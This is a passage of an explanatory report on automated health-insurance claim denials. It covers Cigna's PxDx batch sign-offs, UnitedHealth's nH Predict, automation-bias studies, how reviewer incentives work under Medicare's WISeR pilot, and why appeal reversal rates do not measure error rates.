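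By September 2025 the IRS had begun sending fuller explanations of its denials, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. By the end of that year the IRS had closed the last claims that were not under examination, but about 41,000 were still in examination or appeal, Accounting Today reported. In April 2026, when the two years had nearly run out for businesses denied in the summer of 2024, the IRS (2026) announced a simpler way to request an extension.

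## Whether reviewers under time pressure read the file

Patients have sued the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, claiming that software made the decisions and that review by the companies' doctors was only nominal.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to decide whether to pay for common, fairly cheap tests after patients have had them. A doctor's bill carries one code for the test and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis code is one Cigna accepts as a reason for the test. For a vitamin D test, Cigna accepts more than 200 codes. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can approve the denial.

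Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that medical directors signed denials in bulk without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, which published the investigation, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, explained the business case to ProPublica. In the usual process, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna spent less by paying for a cheap test than by denying it. PxDx made denials cheap as well. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had always paid for without review. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million,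 or roughly $135 a claim, and it added the test. According to the former doctors, Cigna then denied some of these claims without reading them.

### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

The best-known figure about PxDx is that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. ProPublica attributed it to internal documents covering two months of 2022, during which the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims. Its article does not show the calculation.

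The article's web page has a counter that estimates how many claims Cigna could have denied while the reader has been there, but its rate is slightly different. In a copy of the article by Rucker and colleagues in the North Dakota legislature's records, the counter shows 6,618 claims in 5,515 seconds, which is 1.2 claims a second, or about 0.8 seconds a claim. Someone may have inverted the rate when setting up the counter, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

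Cigna's monthly scorecards allow a separate check on the order of magnitude of the 1.2-second figure. Cigna sent them to its medical directors to show the PxDx cases they had cleared, and ProPublica reported that one director had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays. If she had worked eight hours on every one of them and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken about 40 hours in total, or an hour a day. This check relies on former Cigna doctors, who said the scorecard numbers were total denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

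### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. According to Cigna, the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The rest make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Cigna said patients have already had the procedure, so nobody goes without care, and doctors in its network should not bill patients for refused claims. A doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit. Cigna also said its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

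These points about the scale of the harm are reasonable. A refused bill for a few hundred dollars is seldom a high-risk case. But a 94 percent payment rate doesn't show whether anyone read the 6 percent of bills that weren't paid.

Cigna gave its fullest answer in a court filing that both sides' lawyers submitted together, Danas, Tishyevich and colleagues' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The patient's medical record is not on that list. Both accounts seem to agree that the doctors looked mostly at the bill, though they differ about how carefully.

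Whether that is enough depends on the question the doctor is supposed to answer. A doctor adds almost nothing by confirming that a code appears on a list, since the software has already checked. If the doctor has to decide whether the patient needed the test, the bill may not contain enough information. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found that the test had been necessary. The second doctor's letter referred to his records, so someone at Cigna may well have read them by then and still reached a conclusion that the outside reviewer thought was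 wrong.

Cigna also objects to the word "algorithm" and formally denied in court that PxDx is one (Cigna, 2025). In ordinary usage, a list of rules that software applies to codes is an algorithm, but Cigna is right that nothing in the published descriptions involves a predictive model.

### What the court has decided about PxDx

Six Cigna members filed *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using the system.

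Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that, even if the law gave Cigna wide latitude to interpret its own plans, the company could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

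This ruling was about what the plans mean. At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, including the 1.2 seconds, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to read anything. He did decide one factual question on evidence, in Cigna's favor. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, and patients who are refused can't easily tell who or what made the decision. Drozd therefore found that their claims had never gone through PxDx, including the claim of Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

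Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money, Courthouse News reported. Two other claims survived for some of the plaintiffs. One is that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans as written and in members' interests. The other rests on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

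By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The lawyers proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent everyone in their position. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

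### What nH Predict predicts

The UnitedHealth case involves more serious decisions. After a stroke or a bad fall, an older patient may leave hospital for a nursing facility to recover. If the patient has a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan's private insurer decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, supplied a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need this care by comparing them with earlier patients. The estimate accounts for the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

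An accurate estimate of this kind can still be a bad reason to stop paying. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that the median stay among 100 similar patients will be 17 days. About half of them will need longer, so an insurer that ended cover for all 100 on day 17 would cut off those patients too soon.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT in 2023 that naviHealth managers had wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1 percent. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. The families suing UnitedHealth make the same allegation and also allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the prediction. UnitedHealth's Optum division told Becker's that the tool guides recovery planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

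In *AI-Generated Denials* (2026), Ziegler recounts the allegations about one of the patients, Carol Clemens. She entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse, and her doctor prescribed a stay until at least 18 January 2024. Ten days after she arrived, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. She could not eat solid food, walk unaided or say more than a few words at a time. The company rejected her appeal within a day. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. If it is accurate, this account describes a high-risk case. The account does not establish that nobody read her file, because a person could have read it and made a terrible decision.

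### The Senate investigation and the 90 percent error rate

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare is the plan mentioned earlier whose denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled. Its denial rate for nursing facilities rose about ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

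The investigators also obtained minutes of a 2021 UnitedHealthcare meeting about a tool meant to speed up reviews. In early tests, staff handled cases faster and denied more of them. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be correct, since a tool that searches a long file can find things a tired person overlooks. But reviewers might equally have deferred to whatever the tool showed them. Someone would have had to reread the cases without the tool to find out which.

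The report does not identify which denials were wrong or how many nH Predict influenced. Ziegler notes that the staff concluded federal guidance was not specific enough about keeping predictive technology separate from decisions on individual patients.

News reports often say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent. This figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege in their complaint that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. By those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 denials known to be wrong, while nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be far lower than 90 percent, but we can't tell from these figures how much lower.

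A figure that a House committee put to Cigna has the same problem. ProPublica reported that appeals overturned about 80 percent of the contested prior authorization denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, but patients had contested only about one in five denials. These were also not PxDx denials.

### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, began in Minnesota in November 2023, and patients have filed a similar one against Humana in Kentucky. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, the document that tells members what their plan covers. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) summarises a later clarification that limits the surviving claims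 to breaches of that document's terms.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a large set of internal documents dating back to January 2017. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, they include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment. These documents could settle many of the allegations. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over charges that a regulator has approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. None of these rulings decides whether a doctor or the tool made the decisions.

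### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who opens the file may give too much weight to the software's suggestion, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This differs from the failing alleged at Cigna, because a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has not judged the cases at all.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard risk categories while looking at suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These gaps are large, but they don't compare aided with unaided reading, and some of the scans with wrong suggestions may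 have been hard to classify anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. The suggestions improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases a specialist changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make specialists rely more heavily on the bad advice when it did happen.

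Seven percent is much less alarming than the mammography result. The difference may be that participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Claims reviewers rarely do this, because a proposed denial is usually on the screen when they open the case.

Other experiments have found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave Dutch participants a prediction about teachers' performance and asked them to make decisions about the teachers' contracts. Some participants were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second study, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. That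 pattern did not appear in the third, whose participants were civil servants.

This result is narrower than it sounds, because the researchers tested whether people trust a machine more than an expert. A reviewer who defers equally to both would not show up as biased. The civil servants also had a fresh reason to be wary, since they took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm.

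None of these experiments had people decide insurance or benefit claims. They make it plausible that some reviewers, particularly inexperienced ones, defer too much, but they can't show how common this is in a claims office.

### Which way time pressure pushes decisions

Cigna's doctors were also short of time on ordinary cases. The company's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization request and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to an investigation republished by the doctors' group PNHP. Day, a former employee, recalled medical directors telling her they could not do the cases properly in four minutes.

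The best evidence on whether hurried reviewers deny more cases is mixed. It comes from natural experiments, in which something other than the merits of the cases changes how much time people have.

American patent examiners get less time per application as they rise through the ranks. On average, an examiner has about 19 hours to read an application, search for earlier inventions and write up the result. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through their promotions and compared each with their earlier self. The time allowance roughly halves between two of the grades they compared, one junior and one senior. Promotion also brings experience and status, which the researchers had to separate from the loss of time. With less time, examiners searched less and granted more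 patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, by contrast, granted a smaller share of appeals after the Justice Department "streamlined" its procedures in 2002. The Board had a large backlog, and the new rules let a single member uphold a deportation order without writing an opinion, while most reversals still needed a panel of three. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the share of appeals granted fell from about one in four to one in ten. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the government was also cutting the Board from 23 positions to 11, so a change in who was deciding could explain part of the fall.

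The streamlining then accidentally created a cleaner experiment. Many of the immigrants who lost took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads grew by more than 40 percent. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) looked at ordinary civil cases in those courts, which had nothing to do with immigration. Judges in the two circuits became less likely to overturn the lower court, compared with judges elsewhere. The civil cases had not obviously changed, so the most likely explanation is that busier judges examined them less closely.

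Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear Incentives and Mortgage Officers' Decisions*, studied mortgage officers at a US bank who had to meet a minimum monthly quota of loans. Towards the end of the month, the officers processed applications faster and approved more of them, and loans from the last working day were more likely to fall into arrears. Because the quota rewarded approvals, the study cannot separate the effect of haste from the effect of wanting to hit the target.

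### The least-work hypothesis

Hurried reviewers may choose whichever outcome takes the least work to justify, which would explain why pressure produces approvals in one office and refusals in another. A patent examiner has to explain a rejection and find the earlier inventions that support it, whereas a grant needs much less argument. On the immigration board, one member could uphold an order without writing an opinion. An appeals judge who overturns a ruling generally has to explain what the lower court got wrong.

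| Decision-maker | Outcome that took less work | Shift under pressure | More common outcome beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Grant | More grants | Grant |
| Immigration appeals board | Dismiss the appeal | More dismissals | Dismissal |
| Federal appeals judges | Uphold the lower court | Fewer reversals | Upholding |
| Mortgage officers | Unclear | More approvals | Probably approval |

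The hypothesis fits the first three rows and is compatible with the fourth, but a rival explanation is also compatible with all four. In every row, decisions moved towards the outcome that was already more common. The queueing models described earlier predict the same shift for a perfectly conscientious reviewer who has less time to check, without assuming laziness or a dislike of paperwork.

We could tell the two apart if the work of justifying an outcome changed while patients remained just as likely to need the care. Cigna's PxDx system comes close. Adding the nerve test to its list did not make patients any less likely to need the test, but it meant that a refusal took almost no work, and claims that had been approved unread were now denied unread. But executives made that choice, not doctors working quickly through a queue, so it is better evidence about how companies respond to the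 work a decision takes than about how reviewers do.

The student-loan reviewers described earlier were individuals under real pressure, and they could generally reject a claim but not approve one. The Department went from approving nearly all the claims it decided to denying about 90 percent. The least-work hypothesis predicts this shift, which runs against the earlier odds favoring approval. But by then the mix of claims, the administration, and its policy on what evidence was sufficient had all changed.

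An agency could settle the matter with a small trial that gives the same files to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers under the same time limit. One group would have to write a paragraph for every denial, and the other for every approval. If the reviewers were basing their decisions only on probabilities, both groups would deny about the same number of claims.

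## How payment and performance targets affect denials

The way an agency or insurer pays a contractor to review claims can influence the contractor's decisions. In this invented example, each claim is worth $1,000 and reviewers cost the contractor $60 an hour. A proper review takes 20 minutes and costs $20, while signing a decision without reading it takes two minutes and costs $2. The table shows the contractor's profit or loss per claim under three payment rules, before any appeal.

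| How the institution pays | Read and approve | Read and deny | Approve unread | Deny unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburses the contractor's costs | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 for each closed case | $10 | $10 | $28 | $28 |
| 10% of the money that denials save | −$20 | $80 | −$2 | $98 |

A contractor paid a fee per case earns more by working faster, whether it approves or denies, so a hurried contractor would probably choose whichever outcome takes less work to justify. A contractor paid a share of the savings from denials gives up income each time it approves a case. Reimbursing the contractor's costs removes both incentives, but the institution may then pay for slow work.

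The institution can take back the fee when someone overturns a denial. But even if it took back the fee for half of all denials, an unread denial would still earn this contractor $48 on average.

### Targets for closed cases and upheld decisions

Agencies that use their own salaried staff can create similar pressures with targets. In the US Department of Education's student-loan unit, for example, promising claims that reviewers passed to senior lawyers did not count towards the target for clearing the backlog, so passing on more claims would have left less time to review each one. If reviewers had passed on one claim in five, they would have had to read 6,250 a week to reach the unit's goal of 5,000. With the same staff, that would have cut the time for each claim by a fifth.

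An agency might also set a target for how often staff uphold a decision when a claimant asks them to reconsider it, perhaps because frequent reversals suggest poor first decisions. But suppose 100 people ask for reconsideration, 35 of the refusals were wrong, and the target is to uphold 80. Staff who correct every mistake will uphold only 65. To meet the target, they would have to leave 15 wrongful denials in place. The agency could measure the quality of first decisions more safely by having outsiders check a random sample.

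### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026 the US government has been testing payment from savings in traditional Medicare, where it pays for care directly rather than through a private plan. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), requires prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). The services include steroid injections for back pain, surgery for spinal fractures and skin substitutes for wounds. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to get permission in advance.

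A different private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, these vendors have 72 hours to answer a request that arrives through their online portals, or two days if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. A clinician must review every refusal, so this is a form of approve-only automation. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another physician. A doctor can also treat the patient without prior authorization, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

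DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor who receives a refusal can appeal only after performing the procedure and billing Medicare for it. The doctor therefore risks not being paid for the work. If the doctor cancels the procedure, there is no claim to appeal.

CMS pays the vendors a share of "averted" spending, the money Medicare would otherwise have paid, and nothing for an approval. For each service, CMS sets a regional benchmark, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality score. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has alleged that a vendor's share can reach 20 percent, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

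Some of the rules make a wrongful denial less profitable, but they have no effect when the patient gives up. CMS pays the vendor only once per patient, regardless of the number of denials. The National Law Review reports that if the doctor resubmits, CMS withholds the payment for up to a year to see whether the denial stands, and that it takes the money back after a successful appeal.

They may also have no effect when the patient pays. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with back pain, offered to pay for his injection himself after repeated denials. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) reports that he had it in April. GAO says the vendors' pay is calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. By that description, Magnuson's injection could have counted as a saving, even though he and his doctor thought he needed it.

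### What a poor quality score costs

CMS says it audits vendors' decisions and pays less to those that score badly on quality, which includes accuracy and speed. But a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent under the scoring guide, according to EFF (2026), which obtained the guide by suing CMS.

Suppose a vendor would earn $1 million from accurate denials alone. It adds wrongful denials that raise its payment to $1.12 million, but its quality score falls to the bottom, which triggers a 10 percent cut. It still receives $1,008,000, slightly more than if it had been accurate. A 10 percent cut no longer deters wrongful denials once they add more than about 11 percent to the vendor's payment. For a 5 percent cut, the threshold is just over 5 percent.

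This calculation includes only denials that stand after resubmission and appeal, and it excludes the cost of reviewing them. CMS can remove a vendor with a high rate of inaccurate decisions, which would cost the company far more than 10 percent. The strength of that deterrent depends on how many denials the auditors reread, and how soon.

### The first months

According to EFF, CMS's internal status reports show that vendors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Three weeks later it told Zyter, the Arizona vendor,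 that it had learned no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients.

The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for injections in April, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington State, attributes part of the delay to Medicare's regional contractor, which has to issue a tracking number after each decision. According to Virtix's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, this step adds 48 to 72 hours to the company's own three days. The total is six days at most, so the extra step cannot explain an average wait of 15 days or more. Virtix also told the Seattle Times that some doctors leave out documents or are slow to resubmit, which could account for some of the remaining delay.

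Richard Badalamente, who is 88 and looks after his wife, had relied on steroid injections for back pain since 2014. By his account, his doctor sent Virtix a request in early February, and Virtix refused it. He went from one cane to two and then to a walker before Virtix approved a second request, and he had the injection in late April. Because Virtix later approved the injection, it should have earned nothing from the refusal. The payment rule may therefore have worked as CMS intended, even though he was in pain for more than two months.

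Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. These totals do not show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose the 13 services because it suspected misuse, so a careful reviewer and a greedy one might both have high refusal rates.

Approval rates from Texas are also hard to interpret. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarises a Washington Post analysis in which 62 percent of requests were approved initially and 84 percent after human review. The 62 percent may be requests that software approved on its own, in which case people reviewed the rest and refused 16 percent of the total, much as the design intends. But if the figure refers to first decisions, the vendor initially refused 22 percent of requests and later approved them. The analysis compares these rates with a 92 percent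 approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but those plans require prior authorization for a much wider range of care.

A denial that carries a clinician's name may still not have been reviewed. The Oklahoma vendor, Humata Health, refused a spinal procedure because of numbness, although James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that the patient had none. Doctors suspect that AI invents or garbles such details, though Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of it happening. A person working in a hurry could also have made this mistake.

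Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, took the opposite approach to unfinished software. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that it had not fully tested its system and would approve every request until the system worked. Innovaccer blamed CMS for refusing to postpone the start and called automatic approval "the only path available". Under this plan it would earn nothing until the system worked, but approvals were also the only decisions it could issue without clinicians.

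Patients in Ohio still had to wait, whatever became of that plan. In March, doctors there complained of going weeks without an answer, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number in some cases.

### CMS's corrective action

The Ohio portal did not open in January as planned, or by the extended deadline of 5 February. On 20 February CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

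CMS later required a plan from Virtix too, because the company had missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). In March, CMS had also questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns". Lateness is much easier to prove than a pattern of bad denials, since CMS only has to compare two dates. A vendor could meet the time limit by hiring more clinicians or by giving each file less attention, and only an audit of the decisions would show which.

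### Medicare's defence of the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to perform too many. Skin substitutes are the strongest example. Average spending per service on them rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and they made up 83 percent of Medicare's spending on the services now in the WISeR pilot, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. An unnecessary implant or operation can also injure the patient. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs WISeR, said the aim was to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care", though he acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

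CMS also argues that vendors have good reason to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission and lose their payment if an appeal succeeds.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) reports that Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, partly because of an earlier prior authorization programme. An evaluation of prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

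But Medicare normally reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, as Hanson points out, and CMS calls the WISeR payment method "novel". The earlier results are therefore better evidence for prior authorization than for paying reviewers out of savings. A closer precedent for the payment method is a set of Medicare audits for which CMS paid contingency fees. DLA Piper says the denials from these audits led to a large backlog of appeals. WISeR may also add to the appeals workload, and the government, not the vendors, pays the contractors who handle appeals.

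### Fewer procedures

In October 2026 the health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a research letter in JAMA, a medical journal, on the pilot's first six months. They counted patient visits in traditional Medicare that involved the targeted services, and compared the change from 2024–25 to January–June 2026 in the six pilot states with the change in all other states and the District of Columbia. Like the county comparison in Indiana, this cancels out any trend that both groups shared.

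HealthDay (2026) reports that visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the comparison states, and visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services outside the pilot. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the decline. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, because visit counts don't show whether each patient needed treatment.

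Some of the missing care may have been delayed rather than refused. In April, Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. If every patient in a state waited four weeks longer than before, hospitals would perform only about 22 weeks' worth of procedures in the 26 weeks from January to June, a fall of 15 percent, even if the vendor eventually approved every request. Waits may well have been shorter in other states. Monthly figures would help separate delays from refusals, because a longer wait causes a one-time dip, whereas lasting refusals keep the numbers down.

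Other patients may have received care that the count missed. The count would omit Magnuson's injection if Medicare never received a bill for it. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future injections. That would lower the count in Oklahoma, a pilot state, and raise it in Kansas, a comparison state.

CMS plans to monitor patients' hospital stays, deaths, adverse events and use of alternative procedures, according to Federal Budget IQ. These measures could reveal serious harm, but they would probably miss the harm to someone like Badalamente, whose main losses were comfort and mobility.

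### Telling incentives from a poor launch

WISeR's late answers fit a poor launch better than a scheme to profit from denials, since vendors earn money by refusing requests rather than by ignoring them. The program began about six months after CMS announced it, and broken portals can delay or lose requests under any payment rule. Incentives could still contribute, because a vendor that bears its own costs can save money by employing too few clinicians.

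Wrongful denials should become rarer as the software improves if the launch caused them, but if the payment rule is the cause, they should persist, or increase as vendors learn which refusals nobody challenges. A drop in complaints would not be enough to show improvement, because doctors may stop requesting the procedures.

The overall denial rate could also mislead. CMS planned to begin exempting reliable providers on 6 July, first in Washington. To qualify, a provider needs a 90 percent approval rate on at least ten requests, according to The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Suppose a vendor refuses 200 of 1,000 requests. Providers who then become exempt made 400 of the 1,000 requests, including 20 that were refused. Without them, the vendor refuses 180 of 600 requests, and its denial rate rises from 20 to 30 percent although its decisions haven't changed.

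A better test would be to have reviewers whose pay does not depend on the outcome judge a random sample of old requests, both approved and refused, without knowing what the vendor decided. Lost documents and faulty software could cause both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials, though lost documents would tend to cause denials. An incentive to deny should cause many wrongful denials and few wrongful approvals, even where the file was complete.

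The most convincing evidence would come from changing the payment rule. CMS could pay a vendor a flat fee for requests from randomly chosen clinics and a share of savings for the rest. The software, clinicians and coverage rules would be the same for both groups, so a lasting difference in wrongful denials would suggest that the payment rule caused it.

For now, the vendors' different behaviour suggests that payment is not the whole explanation. All six work under a savings-based scheme, yet Innovaccer planned to approve everything while Virtix refused most of what it received. They also cover different states, with different doctors and a somewhat different mix of services.

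### Whether the pilot will continue

Congress may end the pilot before anyone can run such a test. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December, just over three weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers.

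CMS may also expand it. Sutton said in June that CMS was not then considering changes to the list of services. But a planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, discusses adding services that need more urgent decisions, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Many requests for those services would be high-risk cases, and an 83-day wait for an answer could be fatal.

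## What appeals correct and what they miss

A WISeR vendor loses its payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds, but this rule has no effect unless someone appeals. In private Medicare plans, most refusals are not appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

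That works out at about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to conclude that four in five refusals were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and the insurer reverses 80. Assume that every reversal marks a wrongful denial and that the 20 denials it upheld were right. If none of the 900 people who stayed silent was entitled to the care, 80 of the 1,000 denials were wrongful, or 8 percent. If all 900 were entitled to it, 980 were wrongful, or 98 percent. Where a is the share of denials that people appeal and v is the reversal rate:

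lowest possible wrongful share = a × v

highest possible wrongful share = a × v + (1 − a)

KFF's figures give a range of 9 to 98 percent. The width of the range is the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a change in the reversal rate shifts the range without narrowing it. If the insurer in the example had reversed only 40 denials, the range would be 4 to 94 percent.

The true rate is probably far from either end of this range. As with nH Predict, mistakes are probably less common among the denials that nobody appealed. The insurer could narrow the range by reassessing a random sample of the 900 unappealed denials. If a fifth of the sample proved wrongful, the estimated total would be about 260 in 1,000, or 26 percent.

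The outcome of an appeal is also an unreliable sign of whether the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. In that case, the patient was still entitled to the care, so the denial was wrongful, but the first reviewer may have made the only decision the file allowed. An insurer may also reverse a denial because arguing costs more than the treatment. An appeal reviewer can also repeat the first reviewer's mistake, as may have happened with the vitamin D test that Cigna twice refused to cover.

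Comparisons of reversal rates can also be misleading. In 2022, traditional Medicare required prior authorization for three groups of services, and KFF gives separate appeal figures for each. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Service | Share of denials appealed | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
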